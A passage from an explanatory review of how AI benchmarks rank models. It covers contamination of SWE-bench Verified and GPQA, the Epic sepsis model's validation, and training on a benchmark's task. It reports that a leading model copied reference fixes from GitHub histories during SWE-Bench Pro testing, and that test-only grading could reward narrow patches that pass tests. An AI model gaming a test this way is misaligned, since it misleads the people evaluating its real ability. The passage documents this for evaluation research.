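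The order is less stable when the task changes. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) compares ten models on two tests of coding agents. In SWE-bench Verified, the agents fix reported problems in existing software, and in Terminal-Bench 2.1, they work through a command line. Kimi K2 came fourth on the first and eighth on the second, while Gemma 4 26B moved from ninth to sixth. Most of the disagreement between the rankings came from these two models, but someone who chose Kimi K2 for command-line work because of its SWE-bench Verified rank would have been misled. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found larger changes between tests of common sense and the practical tasks those tests might be expected to predict. Models typically moved six or seven places, and the top three on each list had little overlap. The study includes some models from 2022 and 2023, so its exact figures may not apply to current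 ones.

Two tests can rank models in a similar order even if they measure different things. *Gold vs. Translation* used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings of 29 models on native-language tests and on translated versions of MMLU. Tau is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. For an Estonian exam collection, tau was 0.72, which means that about 86% of pairs came out in the same order, ignoring ties. Agreement was weakest for SwedishFacts. The paper warns that strong models tend to do well on many tests, which can make the rankings agree whatever the tests measure. A list that runs from very weak to very strong models will produce a high correlation almost regardless of what is on the tests.

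### Whether the yardstick is fair

A shared benchmark has to treat the models it compares alike. Language-model developers each assemble their own training data, so a benchmark can be close to one model's data and far from another's, and testing on "the same distribution" no longer means using the same test for every model.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives evidence that this affects rankings. Models ranked substantially differently on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and MathQA, a related test. When every model was given a round of practice on the task before testing, the two rankings became much more alike. Equal practice should not have removed so much of the disagreement if it had come only from differences in mathematical ability. The result partly supports the defenders' argument, since it suggests that a familiar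 test can still rank models consistently if the tester first evens out their preparation. However, public leaderboards generally rank models as their developers release them, without this practice.

Combining many benchmarks into one ranking doesn't solve the problem either. Hardt warns that adding weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. Suppose a leaderboard uses each model's average place on three tasks. Model A comes first on two tasks and model B on the third, so A leads with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weaker models enter. They come third and fourth on A's two best tasks, but on the other task they finish between B and A, which pushes A down to fourth. A's average becomes 2 and B's is still 1.67, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

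### Order and level

Even if the familiar test ranks models correctly, a buyer also needs to know how accurate they will be in use. Suppose one model scores 90% on worksheets and another 85%, but they get only 40% and 35% of a school's real supply orders right. The test ranked them correctly, but the school should use neither without checking every order. A regulator with a minimum standard also needs to know how systems perform in use, because even the top-ranked one may fall below the standard.

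One example is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021 by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues, tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

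Epic had reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. At Michigan, the model's AUC was 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of flagged patients went on to have sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case.

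The move to a new hospital was only part of the reason. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and ignored scores from after clinicians had stepped in. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over what counts as the onset of sepsis. This makes the case more troubling for same-distribution testing, because a held-out set labelled like the training data shares its weakness, and a model can score well by recognising what doctors have already noticed. Adding another 405,000 encounters labelled that way would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

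Michigan's figure was one of several. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital that knew only the developer's range could not have told where in that spread its own result would fall.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. It beat the first version at every site and on every measure, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own tests had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were a fair guide, which gives some support to the case for testing on familiar data.

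The workload still differed between sites. Wong and colleagues set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one. At Michigan, about 41 of every 1,000 encounters involved sepsis. The alert would catch about 25 of them, miss 16, and go off for roughly 160 patients without sepsis. Across the four systems, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold without checking could miss many more cases than it expected.

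Each of the four systems had first adjusted the second version to its own past patients, and the researchers then tested it on later patients. This is close to a same-distribution test, using the hospital's own distribution. The statistical guarantee is most useful in this form because it applies to the patients the hospital will treat, though it can still stop holding when practice or the mix of patients changes. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital adopting the model run this kind of local check. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

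## Test questions found in training data

A hospital can keep its test data separate from its training data by testing on later patients. This is harder for developers of language models because they train on text that other people posted, and some of it contains test questions or their answers.

People who call a benchmark contaminated may mean that test items were in a model's training data, that the model's score rose because of them, or that the rise changed its rank. There is strong evidence that items from several well-known benchmarks were in training data. Controlled experiments on small models support the claim that this raises scores, but nobody has a good estimate of how much the leading models gained. The evidence that rankings changed is weak.

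### How test items get in

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that once a benchmark's tasks, answers and discussions are public, they can enter web crawls, fine-tuning sets and the databases that models search.

Answers to coding benchmarks can enter training data through the public projects the benchmarks draw on. SWE-bench Verified, long one of the most cited tests of coding ability, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a bug report and the project's code from before the bug was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. The project's own fix serves as the reference answer and usually remains in its public code, so a developer who trains on a recent copy of that code also trains on the answer, even without using the benchmark's files. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) searched for the reference fixes in The Stack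 v2, the largest public collection of code for training, which ends in September 2023. The collection contained all 12 projects and 78.9% of the fixes.

Developers also have models rewrite existing datasets into new training material. This put paraphrased test questions into the training data of Soofi S, an open German–English model that a German consortium trained between March and May 2026. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) explain that they built one dataset by paraphrasing the training questions of 25 benchmarks, intending to leave out the test questions. But GPQA, the science benchmark that includes GPQA-Diamond, has no training questions, and its only file carries the default label "train" on the hosting site Hugging Face. The developers' software chose files by label, so it paraphrased the test questions, in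 English and in machine-translated German. Outsiders found the questions shortly after release, because the developers had published the data.

The developers tracked benchmark scores during training and noticed nothing odd. The GPQA-Diamond score rose gradually from 32.3% to 43.4%, while the score on the science and engineering part of MMLU rose 9.0 points and the score on HumanEval, a coding test, rose 18.3 points. Nobody trained the same model without the GPQA questions, so it isn't known how much of the 11.1-point rise came from them. Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated every model's averages without them. They also found that the same mistake had let three other benchmarks into the training data, though they had not reported scores on those.

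Synthetic data, which a model writes to train other models, can contain test material even if no one copied a test file. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) warns that deleting exact copies of test questions can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic examples that still point to the answer.

### How testers look for them

**Text overlap.** A developer can search the training data for passages that match the test. OpenAI looked for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4. This finds copies but misses most rewordings. For instance, the pencil problem and its bakery version share no run of 13 words.

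Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss, using the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. To find rewordings, they had one model pick out texts similar in meaning to the test problems and another judge whether each pair had the same logical core. In all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining mix, they found a semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of contest problems from the site CodeForces. All the standard filters together would have removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones. The Soofi developers have since added a text-overlap screen, which would probably have missed many of their GPQA paraphrases. They also now check each dataset against its original publication, which addresses the actual cause.

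The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores. The team has fixed the error. Outsiders could find the copies only because the data were open, so it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo 3 is more contaminated than closed models.

**Canary strings.** Some benchmark builders put a unique string, called a canary string, in their files. Developers can discard any document containing it from their training data, and a model that can recite the string has probably been trained on such a document. The method fails if someone copies or rewords a question and leaves out the string. It also doesn't catch SWE-bench fixes in the projects' own code, which never contained a canary string.

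**Recall probes.** People who can't see a model's training data can still test what the model remembers. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) reports that Liang and colleagues asked models to name the file that needed repair. Models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and up to 53% of tasks from other projects. Some of that gap could come from clearer bug reports, since the builders of SWE-bench Verified chose tasks partly for their clarity.

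*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. The researchers paired each benchmark task with another bug fix from the same project, of similar date and size. They dropped any pair in which a bug report revealed the correct file, which left 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the comparison fixes, a gap of 10 points with a 95% interval from −3 to 23. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the gap was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to 21. Neither result rules out a gap of zero. The comparison fixes were also public, so the models may have trained on them too, which would hide part of any effect.

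Recall probes miss material that a model learned from but cannot recite. *Cross-Context Verification* suggests running the same task in separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised answer will not vary. But a model that reasons well will also give the same answer each time when a bug has one obvious fix.

**Item order.** A benchmark file usually lists its questions in an arbitrary order. A model that wasn't trained on the file should assign that order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. If a tester compares the published order with 99 random shuffles, the chance that the published order gets the highest probability by luck is 1 in 100. The test misses questions that entered the training data separately, in a different order, or reworded. It also requires the model's probabilities, which many commercial developers don't provide.

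The probabilities a model assigns to text are a poor guide to whether a single item was in its training data. Wu and colleagues tried four methods that use these probabilities to tell whether a model had been trained on a given bug fix. The methods' AUCs were mostly around 0.5, no better than guessing. A fix may change only one word, which barely affects the probability of the code around it.

Testers can compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training data end. A sharp drop on the newer items suggests that the model saw the older ones in training, although the newer items may also be harder. Testers can hardly make this comparison with SWE-bench Verified, because most of its fixes date from before 2023 and the training data of nearly all the leading models run to 2024 or later.

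Wu and colleagues therefore estimate exposure in two steps. They first test whether the model trained on the project, by showing it the start of code snippets whose next word is rare elsewhere and hard to guess. If a model that had never seen the project would guess each word with probability p, its chance of getting at least k of n right is

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

With p = 0.1 and 20 snippets, such a model would get about two right. It would get six or more right only about 1% of the time, so a score that high is good evidence that a model was trained on the project. In the second step, Wu and colleagues check whether the reference fix was still in the project's code at the model's cutoff. If it was, they treat the task as probably seen.

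On open models with known training data, this method had an AUC of around 0.9. It can miss a fix that the project has since rewritten but that remains in older copies of the code. For closed models, the result is an inference about training data that nobody outside the company has examined.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and keeping 500. It later stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and explained why in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026).

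OpenAI's first concern was faulty tasks. The company audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI found 59.4% of them flawed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never stated, and in 18.8% they checked for extra functions it didn't mention. The other 5.1% had assorted problems. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 struggled with. The flawed tasks number about 82, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500.

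Recall is more useful when the tests require details that the task description leaves out. In one task, the hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", whose name isn't in the bug report. A programmer who solves the problem correctly will probably choose another name and fail, while a model that can reproduce the original fix from its training data can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its written reasoning contained information from the project's release notes about a parameter that the tests required.

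OpenAI then tested for recall on every task in the benchmark, using GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns and to vary its approach along the way. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference fix and the tests. A judge model rated how much new detail each reply contained, and another check looked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. All three models recalled material from the benchmark. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one task from a fragment of its description, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task and its fix from the task's identifier.

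This is strong evidence that the models had trained on at least some of the tasks or fixes, but it doesn't show how many points they gained as a result. OpenAI didn't report how many tasks produced strong recall, or what any model would have scored without exposure. The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score rose by about as much over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Exposure could therefore account for a meaningful share of recent progress on the benchmark, but OpenAI's published evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion that improvements "increasingly reflect" exposure.

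### What happened to the successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks. Its probing had found fewer and milder signs of recall there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. Five months later, in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review with human supervision had flagged 200 tasks, and a separate review by engineers had flagged 249. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong forum post, independently audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

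These audits are about faulty tasks and don't show that models had trained on the answers, but some models did look the answers up during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' histories. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, measured the effect on one leading model. It had copied reference solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved only 237 of those after the researchers blocked access to GitHub. The 114 lost successes equal 15.6 percentage points on a 731-task test.

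Cutting off network access stops this kind of copying but does not affect what a model learned in training. Dan and colleagues cut it off and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the 642 that remained. The best models are close to saturating the repaired test, although many of them still score differently on a harder subset of 51 tasks.

### Whether exposure raised scores

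One way to measure the effect of contamination is to compare a model's results on questions that were and weren't in its training data. OpenAI did this for exams in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The differences were generally small and went in both directions, so OpenAI concluded that contamination had little effect on the overall results. But it checked for matching text, so any question GPT-4 had seen in other words would have counted as unseen, making the measured difference between the two groups too small.

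Comparing different models is less informative. In a test on tax law, *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) measured contamination of about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 3 Pro was also more accurate, at 94.85% against 85.66%, but it is a newer and generally stronger model, and the paper doesn't claim that contamination caused the difference.

Another option is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems without help from AI, matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, and initially kept the new set, GSM1k, private. Annotators shown one new problem among four old ones picked it out 21.83% of the time, close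 to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier.

Accuracy fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop.

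Suppose a model scored 80% on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions and 72% on GSM1k. The standard errors are about 1.1 and 1.3 points, and the standard error of the difference is

√(1.1² + 1.3²) ≈ 1.7 points.

The 95% margin is therefore about 3.3 points, and the interval for the drop runs from 4.7 to 11.3 points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, but a model that fell from 80% to 78% might have no real gap.

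Zhang and colleagues also found that models with larger drops tended to give the original GSM8K questions higher probabilities, which suggests that some had partly memorised them. The correlation was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation is probably only part of the explanation. The weaker models hadn't simply memorised answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, for example, but it still solved more than half of the new problems. A model that shows no drop may still have been trained on test questions. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model that showed no drop, and Zhang and colleagues thought it unlikely that Mistral had cleaned the data for that model alone. They suspected that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones.

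Spiesberger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that exposure to test questions raises scores, because they controlled the exposure. They split MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, into two halves of 125 puzzles and generated four semantic duplicates of each puzzle in one half. They then trained three versions of each model. The first trained on 10,000 ordinary examples. The second had 500 of those examples replaced with the semantic duplicates, and the third had 500 replaced with exact copies of the same puzzles. Four duplicates of each puzzle per 10,000 examples is the rate they had estimated for MBPP problems in Olmo 3's data.

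The experiments used Olmo 3 and two Qwen models, each with seven to nine billion parameters. After ten passes through the data, the versions trained on semantic duplicates of half the test questions scored 13 to 17 points higher on that half than the versions trained only on ordinary examples. They also scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half, so most of the gain did not come from remembering particular answers. For Olmo 3, part of the gap on the other half arose because the version trained without duplicates fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. Training on exact copies also raised scores on the other half for the two Qwen models, but not for Olmo 3.

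It is unclear how far these figures apply to the leading models, which are much more capable and train on far more data. The experiment used a short final stage of training in which one example in twenty was a duplicate of a MuSR puzzle. The effect varied between benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, rewordings barely helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Training on rewordings of MBPP questions also raised accuracy on HumanEval, a separate coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so it may have taught the model something more general.

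The best available estimates for larger models come from Wu and colleagues, who studied SWE-bench Verified results up to October 2025 and recalculated each score using only the tasks that the model had probably not seen. The top entry was TRAE, a coding agent running on the model Doubao-Seed.

| Estimated time for a human | Solved, all tasks | Solved, probably unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 169 of 194 (87%) | 48 of 57 (84%) |
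| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 205 of 261 (79%) | 73 of 91 (80%) |
| 1 to 4 hours | 19 of 42 (45%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |
| Over 4 hours | 1 of 3 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 394 of 500 (78.8%) | 130 of 174 (74.7%) |

TRAE's total success rate is 4.1 points lower on the unseen tasks, but much of this drop comes from the mix of tasks, since tasks of more than an hour make up 15% of the unseen group and only 9% of the full benchmark. Applying TRAE's success rates on the unseen tasks to the full benchmark's mix gives 77.6%, which reduces the drop to 1.2 points. The same correction reduces the largest drop among the top ten, for OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet, from 8.3 points to 5.3.

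Wu and colleagues emphasise the tasks of one to four hours, on which every top-ten entry lost at least a fifth of its success rate. But at most 25 of these tasks are unseen, so TRAE's 36% success rate on them has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points either way. The ten entries' agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all faced nearly the same tasks and seven used closely related models. Exposure may matter a great deal on hard tasks, but 25 tasks are too few to show whether it does.

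They also found that the relative drop in the overall score shrank from 42.5% for 2023 models to 5.2% for 2025 models, which they attribute to better generalisation. That is plausible, but part of the change would occur even without it, because a few recalled fixes make up a larger share of a weak model's score than of a strong one's.

### Whether rankings changed

Exposure changes rankings only if it helps some models more than others. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten entries kept their order, apart from ties, when Wu and colleagues removed the tasks the models had probably seen. They conclude that the benchmark can still track real progress despite contamination. The order did change on the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench, a similar test covering several programming languages. An entry using DeepSeek-R1 fell from third place to a tie for sixth, and one using OpenAI's o1 rose from seventh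 to fourth. But these recalculated scores are based on only 58 and 71 tasks, and one or two more solved tasks could reverse several changes.

GSM1k gives a stronger reason to suspect that some rankings were wrong. Several lesser-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard did substantially worse on the new problems, while the leading commercial models barely dropped. If one model scores 80% on GSM8K but 73% on GSM1k, and another scores 77% on both, the public test ranks them in the wrong order. A refreshed test would reduce this advantage but not eliminate it, because the models in the MuSR experiment also improved on puzzles they had seen no duplicates of.

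## Training for a benchmark's task without using its questions

A developer can delete every copy and rewording of a test item from the training data and still raise a model's score by training it on other items of the same kind. For example, a developer could prepare a model for a science exam of four-option questions by training it on thousands of newly written four-option science questions. This is training on the test task, and a search of the training data for exam questions would not detect it.

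The drill can raise the score even if the model learns no science. Say the model knows the answers to half the exam but picks the right letter for only 70% of those because the format is unfamiliar. It guesses on the other half and gets a quarter right. Its score is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 47.5%. If the drill teaches it to pick the right letter whenever it knows the answer, its score rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%. A real drill would probably teach some science too, and you can't tell from the exam score how much of the gain came from the science and how much from learning the format.

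*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) introduced the term in its title and applied it to several practices that developers describe openly. Qwen's developers put instruction data into pretraining, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of pretraining data partly by how well each mix did on benchmarks. The researchers don't regard any of these practices as misconduct.

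### The lead of newer models

They compared 56 base models, which are models that have been through pretraining but not instruction tuning, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They split the models at November 2023, about when technical reports began to mention these practices. Newer models might score higher just because they used more computing power, so the researchers fitted this formula, leaving aside random noise:

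A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pretraining, c is the point at which models start to beat guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power, which was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics problems. Models already trained on a task should gain little from more training, while the others should catch up. Older models did gain much more, and the newer models' lead on both benchmarks disappeared. The researchers used the same two datasets for five harder benchmarks, with mixed results.

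| Benchmark | Newer models' lead (points) | Gap after equal practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU Pro (harder, ten options) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The remaining gaps on MMLU Pro and MATH Level 5 were statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the practice material didn't match these tests well enough, since most of its questions had four options and MMLU Pro's have ten. That is plausible, but the gaps could also come from real progress by the newer models.

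The researchers' best evidence comes from changing a test's format while keeping its questions. ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, normally score a model by which answer text it gives the highest probability. Newer models had almost no lead on either. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the lead grew to 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Memorised questions can hardly explain this, because the questions were the same in both formats. The reverse change, removing the letters from MMLU, cut the lead on that test to 0.8 points. The newer models' lead therefore came mostly from being better at multiple choice, with little difference in knowledge.

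The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the style of the test. The newer models' 19-point lead could therefore have reflected real skill at school mathematics, which the older models gained once they had the same kind of training.

### How well equal practice works

Benchmarks also rank models more similarly when all the models have had equal practice. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, fine-tuned 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks before testing them on that benchmark. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks' rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means that two benchmarks put about 76% of pairs of models in the same order before the fine-tuning and 88% after it. How well a base model predicted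 ordinary text before the fine-tuning was a good guide to its rank afterwards, so the fine-tuning probably didn't create this order.

However, the choice of practice material can affect the result. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* reports that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection supplied its 1,000 practice examples. The paper's alternative needs only one example with an answer. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and treats its own most common answer to each as correct.

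With this method, specially trained mathematics models lost almost all of their reported average lead of 27 points over their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead, so equal practice doesn't erase every difference between models. On a test of clinical diagnosis, base models scored poorly at first but about as well as doctors after practice, so an unfamiliar test can also make a model look less capable than it is.

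A ranking after equal practice is most useful to someone who plans to fine-tune a model, while a buyer who will use the model as sold needs to know how it performs without the extra practice. Outsiders also can't easily give many leading commercial models this practice, because some developers restrict fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues tested no model above 14 billion parameters, and nobody outside the companies can say how much of the current leaders' advantage would remain after equal practice.

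### Training environments that resemble benchmarks

Developers now do much of this training in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated places to work, such as a code repository, a copy of a shopping website or a spreadsheet program. Each task has an instruction and a grader. The model attempts the task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring approaches more likely. A benchmark for agents has nearly the same parts. Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*, an interview with Will Brown and Johannes Hagemann of the environment company Prime Intellect, notes that the same environment can be used for both evaluation and training.

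Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Customers who want exclusive use pay four to five times as much. An employee at one startup estimated that customers ask for training environments 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarks.

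Startups such as Mechanize and Fleet sell RL environments, and SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes ones that imitate Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. Dataconomy reports that Mechanize is working with Anthropic and that Surge, a large data-labelling company, has set up a unit to build environments. A newsletter, *Don't Build an RL Environment Startup*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta as the customers to sell to. Palazzolo's *Everyone Wants To Be a Reinforcement Learning Startup* reports that LMArena, which runs a leaderboard based on users' votes, is also moving into the field.

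Some of these products follow public tests closely. In Barber and Denain's first example of an environment, the model must make a code repository's failing tests pass, much as in SWE-bench Verified. Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments, including some based on prominent benchmarks. But one founder told Barber and Denain that coding environments are becoming more like a programmer's job, with a code-hosting site, a task tracker and an editor.

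It is less clear why developers buy them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that researchers who want good results at a model's release take inspiration from the evaluations, perhaps inadvertently. Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder, writes more bluntly in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that laboratories inevitably build environments close to the benchmarks and that "training on the test set is a new art form". Neither identifies a specific laboratory or purchase. Branford and Kraft (2026) write in *The Benchmark Trap* that people assume training examples are tailored to SWE-bench. A company that sells a coding assistant would want bug-fixing tasks even if SWE-bench didn't exist.

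### Whether this is simply learning

Practising a task is an ordinary way to get better at it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare training a model for a benchmark's task to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and athletes came to see it as a good way to train.

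The comparison works for benchmarks whose task is what the user wants done. If a company needs a model to fix reported bugs, and practice on thousands of other bugs makes the model better at it, the higher score reflects an improvement the company wants. The comparison works less well for an exam that stands in for something broader. A multiple-choice science exam gives the model four options, but a user who asks a science question usually doesn't supply possible answers. In the worked example, the drilled model gained 15 points but was no more useful to that user.

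SWE-bench Verified is a hard case. Its bugs come from real projects, and finding and fixing them is real work, so it seems to belong in the first group. But the grader checks only whether the tests pass. As a researcher told Barber and Denain, many solutions can pass the tests, and some involve better engineering decisions than others. Training on this kind of task doesn't reward a model for choosing the better ones, and could even teach it to write narrow patches that pass the tests but make the code harder to maintain.

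Whether training on a benchmark's task is a problem depends on what someone concludes from the score. Practice on similar bugs is legitimate preparation if the conclusion is that the model can repair reported bugs in Python projects so that the tests pass. But the score is only indirect evidence that the model is a good software engineer, and practice can raise it without making the model a better one.

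Training on tested tasks can also displace other training. Truong and colleagues prove that whenever a fixed, published set of tasks omits some that matter to society, there are cases where the developer's highest-scoring model is not the best one for society.

### Why disclosure misses it

The checks that developers publish look for copied or similar items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a careful check of 1,535 training tasks in which a model works through a computer's command line. The check compared them with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Three of the groups were versions of Terminal-Bench, which also tests command-line work. The check could flag a training task for being too similar to a particular Terminal-Bench task, but not for being the same kind of task.

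Requiring developers to report overlap with test items would leave the same gap. Requiring them to list their data sources would reveal a purchase of coding tasks, but not how closely the tasks resembled a benchmark. The EU AI Act's benchmarking requirements don't fill the gap either, because a score doesn't show how a developer prepared for the test. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Barber and Denain say one reason to build environments in-house is to keep training priorities confidential. Outside sellers often don't know how customers use what they buy.

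Even full disclosure would not settle which training counts as training for a benchmark's task, since almost any useful training resembles some benchmark. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can effectively detect, forbid or discourage the practice, so they propose correcting for it.

### Where the gains stop

Researchers can check whether training on a task taught a model something broader by testing it on tasks just outside the training set. *EnvHarness* (2026) has an agent learn from all but one type of household task in ALFWorld, a simulated household, then tests it only on the type left out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends separating training and test tasks further by using different websites for each.

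The test tasks still have to share something with the training tasks. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, points out that if the two are unrelated, an agent's failure to improve doesn't show that it can't learn. But if the training tasks demonstrate the whole test procedure, improvement may only show that the agent reused a template. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which knowledge should carry over and what changes between training and test.

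In a small experiment, *I Spy With My Model's Eye* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to find a target that differed from its surroundings in shape. The gains carried over to finding a T among Ls, but not to a search that required combining shape with colour.

Gains from training on a task can fail to carry over even to other versions of the same task. *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers moved the blocks on a robot's table to new positions within the range used in training. The robots' control programs succeeded less often, and the drop was larger for later programs. By contrast, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) reports that training agents in a simulated workplace also improved their performance outside it, and its researchers credit the variety and realism of the tasks. A founder interviewed by Barber and Denain said that training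 on mathematics tasks carries over less well to other abilities.

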